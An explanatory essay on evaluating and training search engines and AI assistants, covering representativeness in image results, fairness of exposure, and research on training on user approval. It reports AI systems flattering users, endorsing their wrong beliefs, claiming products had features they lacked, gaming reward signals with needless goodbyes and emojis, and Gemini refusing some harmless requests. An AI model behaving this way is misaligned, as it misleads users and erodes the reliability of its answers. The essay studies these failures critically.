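Helpful minus harmful treats one unit of harm as cancelling exactly one unit of help, though there is no particular reason it should. The experiment by Pogacar and colleagues gives a rough check. One of their lists had two wrong pages above eight right ones. If the eight right pages are equally good, that list scores −0.47 by the method of the worked example. A list of pages about cold weather would score 0 and so appear better. Yet students with the mostly right list made correct decisions 59% of the time, against 43% for students with no results, and they chose the opposite of the truth less often.

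So the score seems to count harm too heavily in this case. Without the step that scales the best match to 1, the same list would get +0.03. A technical choice that has nothing to do with medicine decides whether the list appears better or worse than no list. If developers train a system on the score, the weight on harm also affects what the system learns. With a heavy penalty, an assistant could score best by saying nothing useful about health.

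Someone also has to decide what is correct. White and Hassan read the Cochrane reviews and agreed on a verdict for each treatment in the experiment. This method is careful but slow, and reviews change as new trials appear. If a verdict is wrong, the score will penalize the pages that are right and reward a search engine for hiding them.

Many questions have no settled answer to score against. Pogacar and colleagues left out treatments for which the evidence was inconclusive, so their results apply only to questions that have a right answer. Google likewise tells raters not to treat reasonably debatable claims as harmfully misleading, and gives the example of how well different healthcare systems work. This seems right, but raters still have to judge which questions are debatable, and people who hold a minority view will often disagree with them. A search engine could also answer the healthcare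 question with ten accurate pages that all argue for the same system, and a penalty for false pages would not apply.

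## What would make an assistant's answers representative?

Ten accurate pages can mislead as a group because readers also learn from how often things appear across them. Someone who searches for pictures of chief executives and sees almost only men may conclude that almost all chief executives are men. Every picture could be genuine and correctly labelled, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the problem.

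Researchers have studied this mostly with pictures of people at work, because labour statistics show who really does each job.

### Pictures of people at work

*Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) compared Google's top 100 images for each of 45 occupations with US labour statistics. The images were fairly close to reality but slightly underrepresented women, so that a job with equal numbers of men and women would have had about 45% women in its images. The images also seemed to exaggerate whichever gender dominated a job, though the evidence for this was weaker.

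For some jobs the gap was much wider. According to the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015), women made up 11% of the people in the results for "CEO" but 27% of US chief executives.

Kay and colleagues then rearranged the images into sets of eight with different shares of women. They asked participants to pick one image for a business presentation and to rate how well the set matched the occupation. Participants tended to pick images of the gender that dominates the job, and they rated sets higher when that gender was more common. This held after the researchers accounted for how professional or attractive the people pictured looked.

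Someone who needs only one image can reasonably pick the typical one. If nine in ten construction workers are men, a man is the obvious choice for a slide. But if everyone reasons this way, a system trained on their choices will learn to show only men.

In the last study, people estimated the share of women in various jobs, and their estimates were quite accurate. Two weeks later they saw a rearranged set of images and estimated again. In percentages, the results fit roughly this formula:

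new estimate = 7 + 0.80 × first estimate + 0.07 × share of women in the images

Someone who first said 30% would say about 33% after seeing a set of images with 25% women, and about 37% after a set with 75%. The paper describes the effect as a shift of about 7%, meaning that the images had a 7% weight in the new estimate. Even going from no women to all women would move the estimate by only seven percentage points.

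Pictures seem to matter more when people know little about the subject. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, showed 130 Americans pictures for four obscure jobs, such as peruker (a wig maker). Some sets had nine men for every woman, and others had equal numbers. People said a typical member of the profession was a woman 31% of the time after a mostly male set and 58% of the time after a balanced one. They were also more likely to choose the woman from a pair of job candidates after a balanced set. By the formula above, the same change in the pictures would have moved an estimate by less than three points. The two studies asked different questions, but a lack of prior knowledge probably explains much of the difference in their results. This is a concern for assistants because people often ask about things they don't know.

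Vlasceanu and Amodio had taken these proportions from real searches for the word "person", in the local language, in up to 52 countries. Google showed a larger share of men in countries with more gender inequality. Inequality accounted for only about a quarter of the variation between countries.

### From pictures to language models

A photograph of a doctor usually shows the doctor's gender, which a sentence can leave out. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, compared Google's images with news text for about 3,000 social categories, such as "nurse" and "neighbour", and found stronger gender associations in the images. For the 685 occupations they could match with US labour figures, the average share of men was about 54% in the figures and 58% in the images.

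They also ran an experiment in which 423 people looked up occupations in Google Images or Google News, or looked up unrelated things such as apples. Afterward, the people who had searched for images had stronger gender associations, while those who had searched the news were about the same as those who had looked up unrelated things.

Text can be skewed too, especially when a system has to make up details. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, had ChatGPT write 34,560 résumés for applicants with male or female names in 54 occupations. In these résumés, women were on average 1.6 years younger than men and had 0.9 years less experience, although US census data show no clear age difference between men and women at work. When ChatGPT rated the résumés for quality, it scored older applicants higher, and age raised men's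 scores more than women's. The model was GPT-4o mini, which is now two years old, so current models may behave differently.

Each résumé in that experiment is plausible on its own, including one for a 34-year-old female architect. The skew shows only when someone compares thousands of résumés, so a rater who judges one answer at a time cannot notice it.

The same researchers found that women looked younger than men across nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. In another experiment, people found a picture of someone in an occupation and then guessed the age of its members. Those who had found a picture of a woman guessed 5.5 years lower on average than those who had found a picture of a man. This difference somewhat overstates the effect of the pictures, since participants chose their own. Compared with a control group that saw no such pictures, a woman's picture lowered the guess by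 1.75 years and a man's raised it by 0.64.

### Representative of what?

Representativeness depends on the reference mix. If *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on are the shares that the system shows of each category, and *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares in the reference, a simple measure of the mismatch is:

*D* = ½ × (|*q*₁ − *p*₁| + |*q*₂ − *p*₂| + …)

*D* is 0 if the mixes are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. With two categories, it is the difference between the mixes' shares of either category. Google's results for "CEO" were 11% women and the US workforce figure was 27%, so *D* was 0.16.

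But that figure includes the heads of many small firms. In 2015, women ran about 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Measured against that share, the mismatch is 0.06, and Google was showing too many women. Measured against an ideal of equal numbers, the mismatch is 0.39. So whether the same results show too few women or too many depends on the reference chosen, which the query "CEO" doesn't specify.

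| Reference | Women in 20 pictures of chief executives | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The world: all US companies | 5 | Includes firms the user may not have in mind |
| The world: the Fortune 500 | 1 | Leaves out most chief executives |
| The available documents | 2, if Google's results matched the pictures online | Copies the choices of whoever took and published the pictures |
| Expert opinion | Whatever the experts recommend | Experts may disagree, or may just point to the statistics |
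| Equal showing | 10 | Misinforms anyone who takes the pictures as a sample |

The available documents can be a biased reference, even though they look neutral because the developer doesn't have to choose any numbers. As Kay and colleagues point out, a representative index of biased material will reproduce its bias. They couldn't tell whether the skew they measured came from the web or from Google's ranking.

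Using expert opinion as the reference changes little for pictures of executives but a lot for disputed claims. An assistant that reflected medical opinion instead of public opinion would almost never endorse antibiotics for colds.

Showing groups in equal numbers is easier to defend as a way to change people's expectations, which the hiring experiment suggests it can do, than as a way to inform them. Kay and colleagues set out stereotyped, realistic and balanced results as design options and declined to pick one. Statistics can't determine who should have the authority to choose.

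Auditors face the same choice. Rohrbach et al. (2026) found that women made up well under half of the people in Google's images for political searches, but described the evidence of underrepresentation as "mixed". Both can be true. If women held 30% of the seats in a hypothetical country's parliament and appeared in 35% of the pictures, they would be underrepresented relative to the population but overrepresented relative to parliament.

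The developer also has to decide which categories to compare and at what level. A page could have the right share of women and still make all of them look too young. An average can also hide errors that cancel out. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI, comments on a study of language models that screen job applicants. The models favoured men in male-dominated jobs and women in female-dominated jobs. The average bias was close to zero, even though in occupations with fewer than 10% women, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screening.

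### Sharing attention

Search engines traditionally sort results by how likely each one is to be relevant, a rule called the Probability Ranking Principle. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, explain why this can produce an unrepresentative page even when the relevance estimates are perfect. Suppose 73% of people who search for "CEO" would be happy with any given picture of a man, and 27% with any given picture of a woman. Every picture of a man then ranks above every picture of a woman, so the first page shows only men, even though those percentages exactly match the shares of men and women who are CEOs.

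Their remedy is to treat exposure, the attention an item gets because of its position, as something to share out. In their example, six people apply for a software job. The three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. If attention falls with rank as it does in nDCG, the top three places get 64% of it and the bottom three 36%. An average difference of 0.03 in relevance thus becomes a gap of almost 30 percentage points in exposure. (Singh and Joachims say that the women get "30% less exposure". By their own formula, each woman gets on average about 45% less than each man.)

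One fair rule would give each group exposure in proportion to its relevance, which here means 49% for the women. A ranking that keeps the groups in blocks can do this only if it randomizes which group comes first. Putting the women first in 47% of searches and the men first in the other 53% gives the women 49% of the exposure. This crude mixture lowers the ranking's average usefulness to employers, as measured by DCG, by about half a percent. Singh and Joachims give an efficient method for finding the most useful random mixture that satisfies a chosen rule.

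The loss is only half a percent here because the applicants' scores are nearly equal. If the women's scores were much lower, proportional exposure would give them less attention, and employers would lose more under a rule of equal exposure.

Job applicants benefit from being seen, but the executives in stock photographs mostly don't, so with "CEO" the main concern is what the viewer learns. The sharing rule is useful whether the aim is to benefit the people shown or to inform the viewer. It would also matter for an assistant that recommends a single applicant, plumber or book, because the one it names gets all the attention even when another is nearly as good.

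### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024, Google suspended its Gemini assistant's generation of pictures of people, about three weeks after introducing the feature. Users who asked for German soldiers from 1943 had received pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms, and requests for America's founding fathers had produced similar errors. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, wrote on the company's blog that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. He added that the model had become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

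Someone who asks for a picture of "a doctor" leaves the country and period open, so a varied set of pictures is reasonable under several references. But a request for a German soldier in 1943 specifies the population, and historians know a good deal about who was in it. Gemini's rule called for variety regardless of the reference the request implied. Dropping the rule would not have made the system neutral, because its pictures would have followed the mix in its training data.

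Blunt instructions seem to cause similar problems in hiring. Carrasco Farré told SMC España that instructing the screening models to be neutral had almost no effect. Instructing them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, far more than the original bias of about 2.7% in the most segregated occupations.

### How approval reduces variety

An assistant can start with a representative mix of answers and lose it in training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace much of the loss to typicality bias, people's tendency to prefer familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarizes their evidence that even when two answers are equally correct, raters tend to favour the one more likely to come from a base model, which has only learned to predict text.

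A mild preference of this kind can have a large effect because of how the training works. If β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the assistant close to its starting point, the best compromise between reward and penalty is:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Now suppose the reward is an answer's quality plus a bonus for being typical, α × log(old probability). Among answers of equal quality, this gives:

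new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β)

An exponent above 1 makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. For example, a model might make the chief executive in a story a man 73% of the time and a woman 27% of the time, in line with the US workforce. The share of women falls to 12% if α equals β, which makes the exponent 2, and to 2% if α is three times β, which makes it 4. A slight preference among raters for the familiar version of the story is enough to cause this, even if none of them preferred male executives as such, provided that the executive's gender is part of what makes the story familiar.

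More ratings wouldn't help, just as they wouldn't where raters prefer a falsehood.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, a 2026 paper on why models keep reusing the same names, cites work by Liu that traced the loss of variety to training on preferences. Training on examples of good answers had preserved variety. After preference training, a model's answers to the same question all had the same meaning for between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. That may be fine for questions with one right answer, which a model *should* answer the same way each time, but it is a problem for stories, advice and disputed questions.

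*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also cites a study by Doshi and Hauser in which help from AI raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike. A rater who saw one story at a time would have approved of the change.

Some of the lost variety can be recovered. Zhang and colleagues report that asking a model for several answers with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee, increases variety in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. The fine-tuning paper found that some models are too varied for their task, and that further training on examples can raise or lower variety toward a target. The developer still has to supply that target, which amounts to a reference mix.

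### Kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways a model could reflect a range of views on questions of value. Suppose users ask whether the law should require companies to have more women on their boards, and 60% of the population thinks it should.

- An **Overton pluralistic** model sets out all the reasonable positions in one answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society finds acceptable.
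- A **steerably pluralistic** model answers from a particular perspective when someone asks for it, for example as a libertarian or a trade unionist might.
- A **distributionally pluralistic** model gives answers in the same proportions as the population, so it would say yes to about 60 users in 100 and no to the other 40.

Only distributional pluralism meets the definition of representativeness above, and it is an odd way to answer an individual. Each user would hear one side, chosen more or less at random, without knowing that the next user might hear the other. Distributional pluralism makes sense for a series of pictures, or for a model that researchers use to simulate a survey.

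An Overton pluralistic answer suits someone who is trying to make up their mind. But it need not show how many people hold each view, so a position with 2% support could get the same space as one with 60%. Someone also has to decide which positions are reasonable. On a factual question like whether antibiotics help with colds, a developer who counted every popular belief as reasonable would include answer A among the options.

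Steerability lets users choose the perspective an answer takes, which works well for someone who wants to understand an opponent. Someone who only asks for their own side will get a skewed picture, though at least they will have chosen that perspective.

Sorensen and colleagues also present evidence that standard training on human feedback can make a model's spread of answers less like that of a human population, as we would expect from typicality bias.

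### Whose reactions count

A training signal built from users' reactions is a sample of those users, and usually not a random one. Suppose 80% of an assistant's users rate one answer in a hundred, and the other 20%, who are keener or angrier, rate eight in a hundred. The smaller group then supplies two thirds of the ratings. Clicks cover more people than ratings do, but they still give more weight to heavy users and none to people who have given up on the product. (What people choose and what they say they want can differ as well.)

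Hired raters are a different sample. The 40 or so contractors who helped train InstructGPT were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich object in *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) that this kind of training lets developers decide which values are desirable, with little outside oversight.

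Raters' attitudes can affect whether they notice bias. *Representativeness and face-ism*, a study of gender bias in image search, cites evidence that people with sexist attitudes are less likely to recognize biased results. So a developer who asked users to report skewed results would get the fewest reports from people whose beliefs the results confirm.

PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, was an attempt to show whose preferences the ratings reflect. It links people's ratings of language models' answers to a survey of each person's background and views, and covers 1,500 people from 75 countries in about 8,000 conversations with 21 models. Different groups raised different topics and preferred different models, so which model came out best depended partly on who was in the sample. PRISM is also skewed, because its participants came from an online platform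 for paid research and almost all the conversations were in English.

A broader sample doesn't remove a preference that everyone shares. Kay and colleagues found no significant difference between men and women in how they picked and rated pictures of occupations. Recruiting equal numbers of both would have been fair to the raters, but it probably wouldn't have removed the preference for stereotyped pictures.

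Raters also need varied answers to choose from, because even a perfectly representative panel can only pick among similar values if those are all the candidate answers express. Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading language models. The researchers therefore generated deliberately varied candidates for Community Alignment, their dataset of nearly 200,000 comparisons.

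## What happened when assistants were trained on users' approval?

OpenAI and Meta have both trained assistants on their own users' reactions and published some of the results. Users' reactions mostly improved, as intended, but one assistant began flattering users and another started saying goodbye for no reason. The companies often changed several things at once, so their accounts don't always show how much of the change in behavior came from training on approval. Other researchers have tested some of the possible causes separately.

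### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users to the signals the model trained on. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong.

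The new model did well on most of OpenAI's automated tests, and the few users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some experienced staff who test each model by hand thought it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI hadn't told them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although its published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

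OpenAI chose to release a model with good metrics despite a few people's unfavorable impressions of it. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

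The updated model complimented users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI wrote afterwards that it hadn't fully recognized how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably added to the shift. In some cases, the model's memory of a user also made the flattery worse. But OpenAI's account doesn't include a comparison of versions trained with and without the thumbs reward, so nobody outside the company can say how much that reward contributed.

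User feedback also helped expose the problem, because it was among the signals OpenAI watched over the weekend. The verdicts may have differed because people judge a single reply differently from a week of replies. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement published a few days before the full account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In the full account, it also said it would add tests for sycophancy and would block a release over bad behaviour even when the A/B tests looked good.

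The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on millions of users' choices between two answers shown side by side. The New York Times reported that the company had tried several candidate versions of the April update, and that the one it released did well partly because its users were more likely to come back. If that is right, dropping the thumbs reward might not have been enough, since return rates could still have favoured the most flattering candidate. The Journal also reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for "better use of user signals" in a December 2025 memo. The phrase is vague, but it suggests that the company still saw users' reactions as a way to improve ChatGPT.

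### Hearts and goodbyes

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cleaner experiment by Meta. Users of the company's chat app can put a heart, or "love" reaction, on a reply from the Meta AI assistant. Meta trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which ones would get a heart.

Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. Meta chose hearts as a training signal anyway because they are easy to interpret and correlate with users staying. Users whose share of hearted replies on the first day was ten percentage points higher had about 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up ratings, the odds were 5% higher.

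The reward model predicted hearts very well. Meta had already run A/B tests on ten versions of its assistant, none of them trained directly to win hearts. The reward model's average score for each version correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users.

Meta then trained three versions that differed only in how much weight the heart predictor had in the reward. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

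| | Hearts have no weight | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from users | About 1,000 per million replies | 9.7% more | 28% more |
| Helpfulness score | Baseline | 4% lower | 16% lower |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The assistant therefore learned to say goodbye, even when the user hadn't finished the conversation. In one exchange, a user typed gibberish several times and the most heavily trained version said goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

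Replies also became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Safety scores fell somewhat in both versions. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even an appropriate one, so the heart predictor gave refusals lower scores, and Meta relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

Han and colleagues list the 28% gain among their main results and say they achieved it "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in the helpfulness score. That score comes from another reward model, trained on expert annotators' choices, so it's difficult to say what 16% means for a user. Still, the score clearly fell, and it fell further as the weight on hearts increased.

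The heart predictor still predicted hearts accurately after Meta had trained against it, but hearts became a worse sign of the things Meta wanted them to stand for. The hearted replies that Meta's researchers read included cheerful replies, goodbyes, and factual answers that users perceived as correct. A user who believes antibiotics treat colds would perceive answer A, which names an antibiotic, as correct.

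### Characters people keep talking to

Meta's second paper, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), covers the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, a product whose main purpose is engagement. It describes 15 successive versions of the model behind these characters, eight of them deployed after the public launch in July 2024.

The company compared each new version with the current one in a week-long A/B test. It measured breadth (roughly how regularly people used the characters) and depth (the amount of activity per person who used them). Seven of the eight versions improved engagement. Version 14, for instance, raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%.

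Not all of this came from telling people what they like to hear. Letting characters make pictures when asked raised breadth by 1.7%. A version that could also offer pictures unasked, and that included other improvements, added another 2.1%. The characters also got much better at staying in the roles users gave them.

Version 12 was the exception, leaving breadth almost unchanged and cutting depth by 2.9%. Before the test, a reward model trained on user traffic had scored version 12's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high figure, while one trained on internal conversations had done so only 43.7% of the time. Emoji use had also risen sharply, another warning sign. Meta concluded that it had trained the model to a point where the reward model's scores were unreliable, and it now treats a win rate above 65% as a sign of trouble. In the hearts experiment the reward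 kept predicting users' reactions, but with version 12 the reward model stopped predicting even engagement.

Meta's main reward came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. It also built models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. These predictions agreed fairly well with the annotators' choices, but Nie and colleagues judged them unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

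- **Delayed feedback.** Users tend to skip the thumbs-up when the assistant asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer. A model trained on thumbs would learn to write long answers without asking.
- **Endings.** Many thumbs-ups come at the end of a conversation, among thank-yous and good-nights, so the signal rewards flattery. The paper compares this with the problem at OpenAI.
- **Uneven ratios.** The balance of positive and negative ratings differs between uses such as romantic role-play and making images. A reward model can score well by recognizing the use and ignoring the quality of the reply.
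- **Earlier turns.** The predictors gave too much weight to how happy the user already seemed, and too little to the latest reply.

Meta still used the two predictors in a weaker role, to help rank replies that the model would later imitate. The reason seems to be that choosing among a few existing replies makes it less likely that the model will learn strange ones that a predictor scores too highly.

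Some of the drift in style had causes other than rewards. In one experiment, Meta hid all emojis from the reward model so that it couldn't favour them, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of training. The researchers attributed this to the assistant copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. So if an assistant becomes more effusive, its developer can't assume that users' ratings caused the change.

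The paper has little information about accuracy. None of the reply characteristics it lists as its most important measures, such as length, sentiment, preachiness and needless refusals, concerns accuracy. It reports standard tests of knowledge and reasoning only up to version 7, before the launch, and on those tests the model scored somewhat below the one Meta had started from. The effect of nine months of training for engagement on the characters' accuracy is therefore unknown.

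### Does a warmer assistant make more mistakes?

Training Meta's assistant on users' heart reactions made it more cheerful. That would be harmless if tone and accuracy were independent. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether they are.

The 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* describes an experiment on five models, from a small Llama model to GPT-4o. The researchers took 3,667 replies from real conversations between people and language models and had each one rewritten to sound warmer while keeping its content. They trained the models on the rewritten conversations, then compared each with its original version on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

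The warm models made more mistakes on all four tasks. Their error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia, an average of 7.4 points. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above the average for plain questions.) The original models were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the task, so the average task had about 60% more errors.

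The gap depended on what else the user wrote with the question. It grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France. It shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration or deference towards the model.

Several checks support the idea that warmth was responsible:

- Three of the models, trained on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, did about as well as the originals or better.
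- The warm models kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, except that the smallest did worse on the knowledge test.
- Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.4 points to 7.0.
- Simply instructing two of the models to be warm, without any training, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

One weakness of the experiment is that its recipe for warmth included "validating language" along with empathy and informality. If some of the rewritten replies agreed with users more than the originals had, the models learned agreement directly, and the experiment shows less about tone than it seems to. Ibrahim and colleagues also never used approval as a reward. Their results are relevant to approval only because Meta found that training on hearts makes replies warmer. The same accuracy tests would be worth running on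 Meta's three versions, which differ only in the weight on hearts.

### Being told you are right

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether 2,405 people in the United States preferred a flattering assistant.

The researchers first checked how flattering existing assistants were. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, using only cases where the forum had decided the poster was. On average, eleven leading models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

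In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the person in one of these quarrels and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 participants described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight turns. One version of the model had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had instructions to treat them as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint).

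After the live chats, people who had talked to the flattering version felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. They also trusted it more, rated its replies 9% higher in quality, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. The effects on people's judgment were larger in the experiments with imagined quarrels. Participants in those experiments also wrote a message to the other person, and 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one.

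Participants didn't seem to notice the flattery. They often described the flattering model as objective, fair or honest, and participants described the critical model that way at about the same rate. A friendlier tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or to their willingness to make amends. If warmth does harm, it may do so mostly by changing what a model says, as in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, and less by making the same advice more persuasive.

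These results probably overstate how much people prefer flattery to honest advice. In the live chats, Cheng and colleagues instructed the critical version to find fault with the user whatever the story was, and nobody had established who was in the wrong. Some of those participants were presumably in the right and had good reason to rate it lower. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version for comparison, and explain that people often took neutral replies as agreement. They also asked people whether they would come back, but didn't observe whether they did. Still, people also preferred flattery in the imagined quarrels, where the critical reply matched the forum's verdict.

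### Claims the user can't check

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a case with a definite answer, whereas flattery about a quarrel is hard to call false. In their simulated shop, a user who wants a product with a particular feature, such as 5G support, asks an assistant about it. The user can see prices but not features. The assistant's information may show that the cheapest product has the feature, show that it lacks the feature, or leave this unclear.

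The researchers compared a Llama model before and after training that rewarded it for users' immediate satisfaction. This is how often it claimed that the product had the feature:

| What the assistant's information showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

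The training left the assistant's claims with little value as evidence. Suppose half the products have the feature, and the assistant says that a particular one does. Before training, the claim would be true 87.5 / (87.5 + 11.8), or 88%, of the time. After training, it would be true 97.8 / (97.8 + 67.9), or 59%, of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

The model apparently still had the right information. When the researchers put the question to it as multiple choice and measured the probability that it gave to each option, its estimates had not deteriorated in the same way as its claims. They call this indifference to truth "bullshit", following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, and measure it with an index:

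index = 1 − |correlation between what the model holds likely and what it claims|

An honest model scores near 0. So does a systematic liar, because its claims still depend on its beliefs, even though it claims the opposite of what it believes. A model that says "yes" whatever it believes scores near 1.

This was a small model trained in a simulated shop, and a commercial developer would normally add other rewards. But the setup is reasonably close to a common situation. A shopper who rates the assistant straight after the conversation cannot know whether the product supports 5G, so an encouraging falsehood gets as high a rating as an encouraging truth. The rest of the study, on vaguer faults such as empty rhetoric, is less reliable because the people who labelled examples agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict.

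*Search Arena* (2025), by Mihran Miroyan and colleagues, collected more than 24,000 conversations in which people compared two assistants that could search the web, with about 12,000 votes for the better one. People tended to vote for answers with more citations, even when the cited pages didn't directly support the claims. This may be because a busy reader can count links at a glance but has to open them to check the claims. A model trained on these votes could learn to add links without becoming more accurate.

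### Competing for customers, voters and likes

Companies will also train models to win over other people's audiences. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. The models wrote two versions of each. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 people with different personalities, who commented on both versions and picked the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained Qwen and Llama on the winning versions.

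The researchers tried two training methods. The results below are for the method that also taught the writers to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o checked the texts for misleading claims.

| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained self | Misleading texts before | Misleading texts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
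| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The abstract's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, comes from the fifth row of the table. It is correct, but it describes a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of one model's posts, and the same measure fell in the other model. The abstract's figures for sales and elections also pair a gain from one training run with a harm from another, so the table is less likely to mislead.

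El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Across both models and both training methods, harm increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stick to the truth.

But falsehoods can't explain most of the gains. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose by about 0.3 percentage points. Even if every extra misleading pitch won a comparison it would otherwise have had a 50% chance of winning, Llama's win rate would have risen by less than 0.2 points, and it rose by 5.9. Unless the checker missed a great many misleading pitches, most of the improvement came from better or more appealing writing, and the falsehoods were a by-product. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that a developer could penalize false claims and keep most of the sales.

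The simulated audience is a limitation. In the one comparison with real people, participants chose the trained Llama's pitches 520 times out of 925, or 56.2%, very close to the simulated figure. The researchers didn't repeat this comparison for elections or social media.

### Did anyone ask the users?

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that none of the sycophancy studies they reviewed measured how people perceive the behaviour, even though the word describes an attempt to win someone's approval. In a typical test, researchers ask a model "Are you sure?" and count how often it abandons a correct answer. A model might do that because it is generally unreliable, and a user might find the reversal irritating. Batzner and colleagues suggest that researchers who don't measure perception should use a more modest term, such as "agreeableness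 bias".

This is a good objection to claims about what users want. Ibrahim and colleagues show that warm models agree with more false statements, but not that anyone likes them better for it. The objection is much weaker against claims about accuracy. An assistant that says a phone has 5G when it doesn't has misinformed the user, whatever we call the behaviour and however the user feels about it.

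Cheng and colleagues answer part of the objection because they asked people to rate the replies. Their results also point to a problem with counting only what users recognize as sycophantic. People who see through flattery may rate it lower, so the flattery that earns the most approval could well be the kind that users take for an honest opinion, which such a count would miss.

It is still largely unclear what people would want if they knew. In the live chats, participants rated the model before the researchers told them it had been set up to agree or disagree. Some who had praised its honesty might have wanted to change their scores.

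## How does a mild taste for agreement become a large loss of accuracy?

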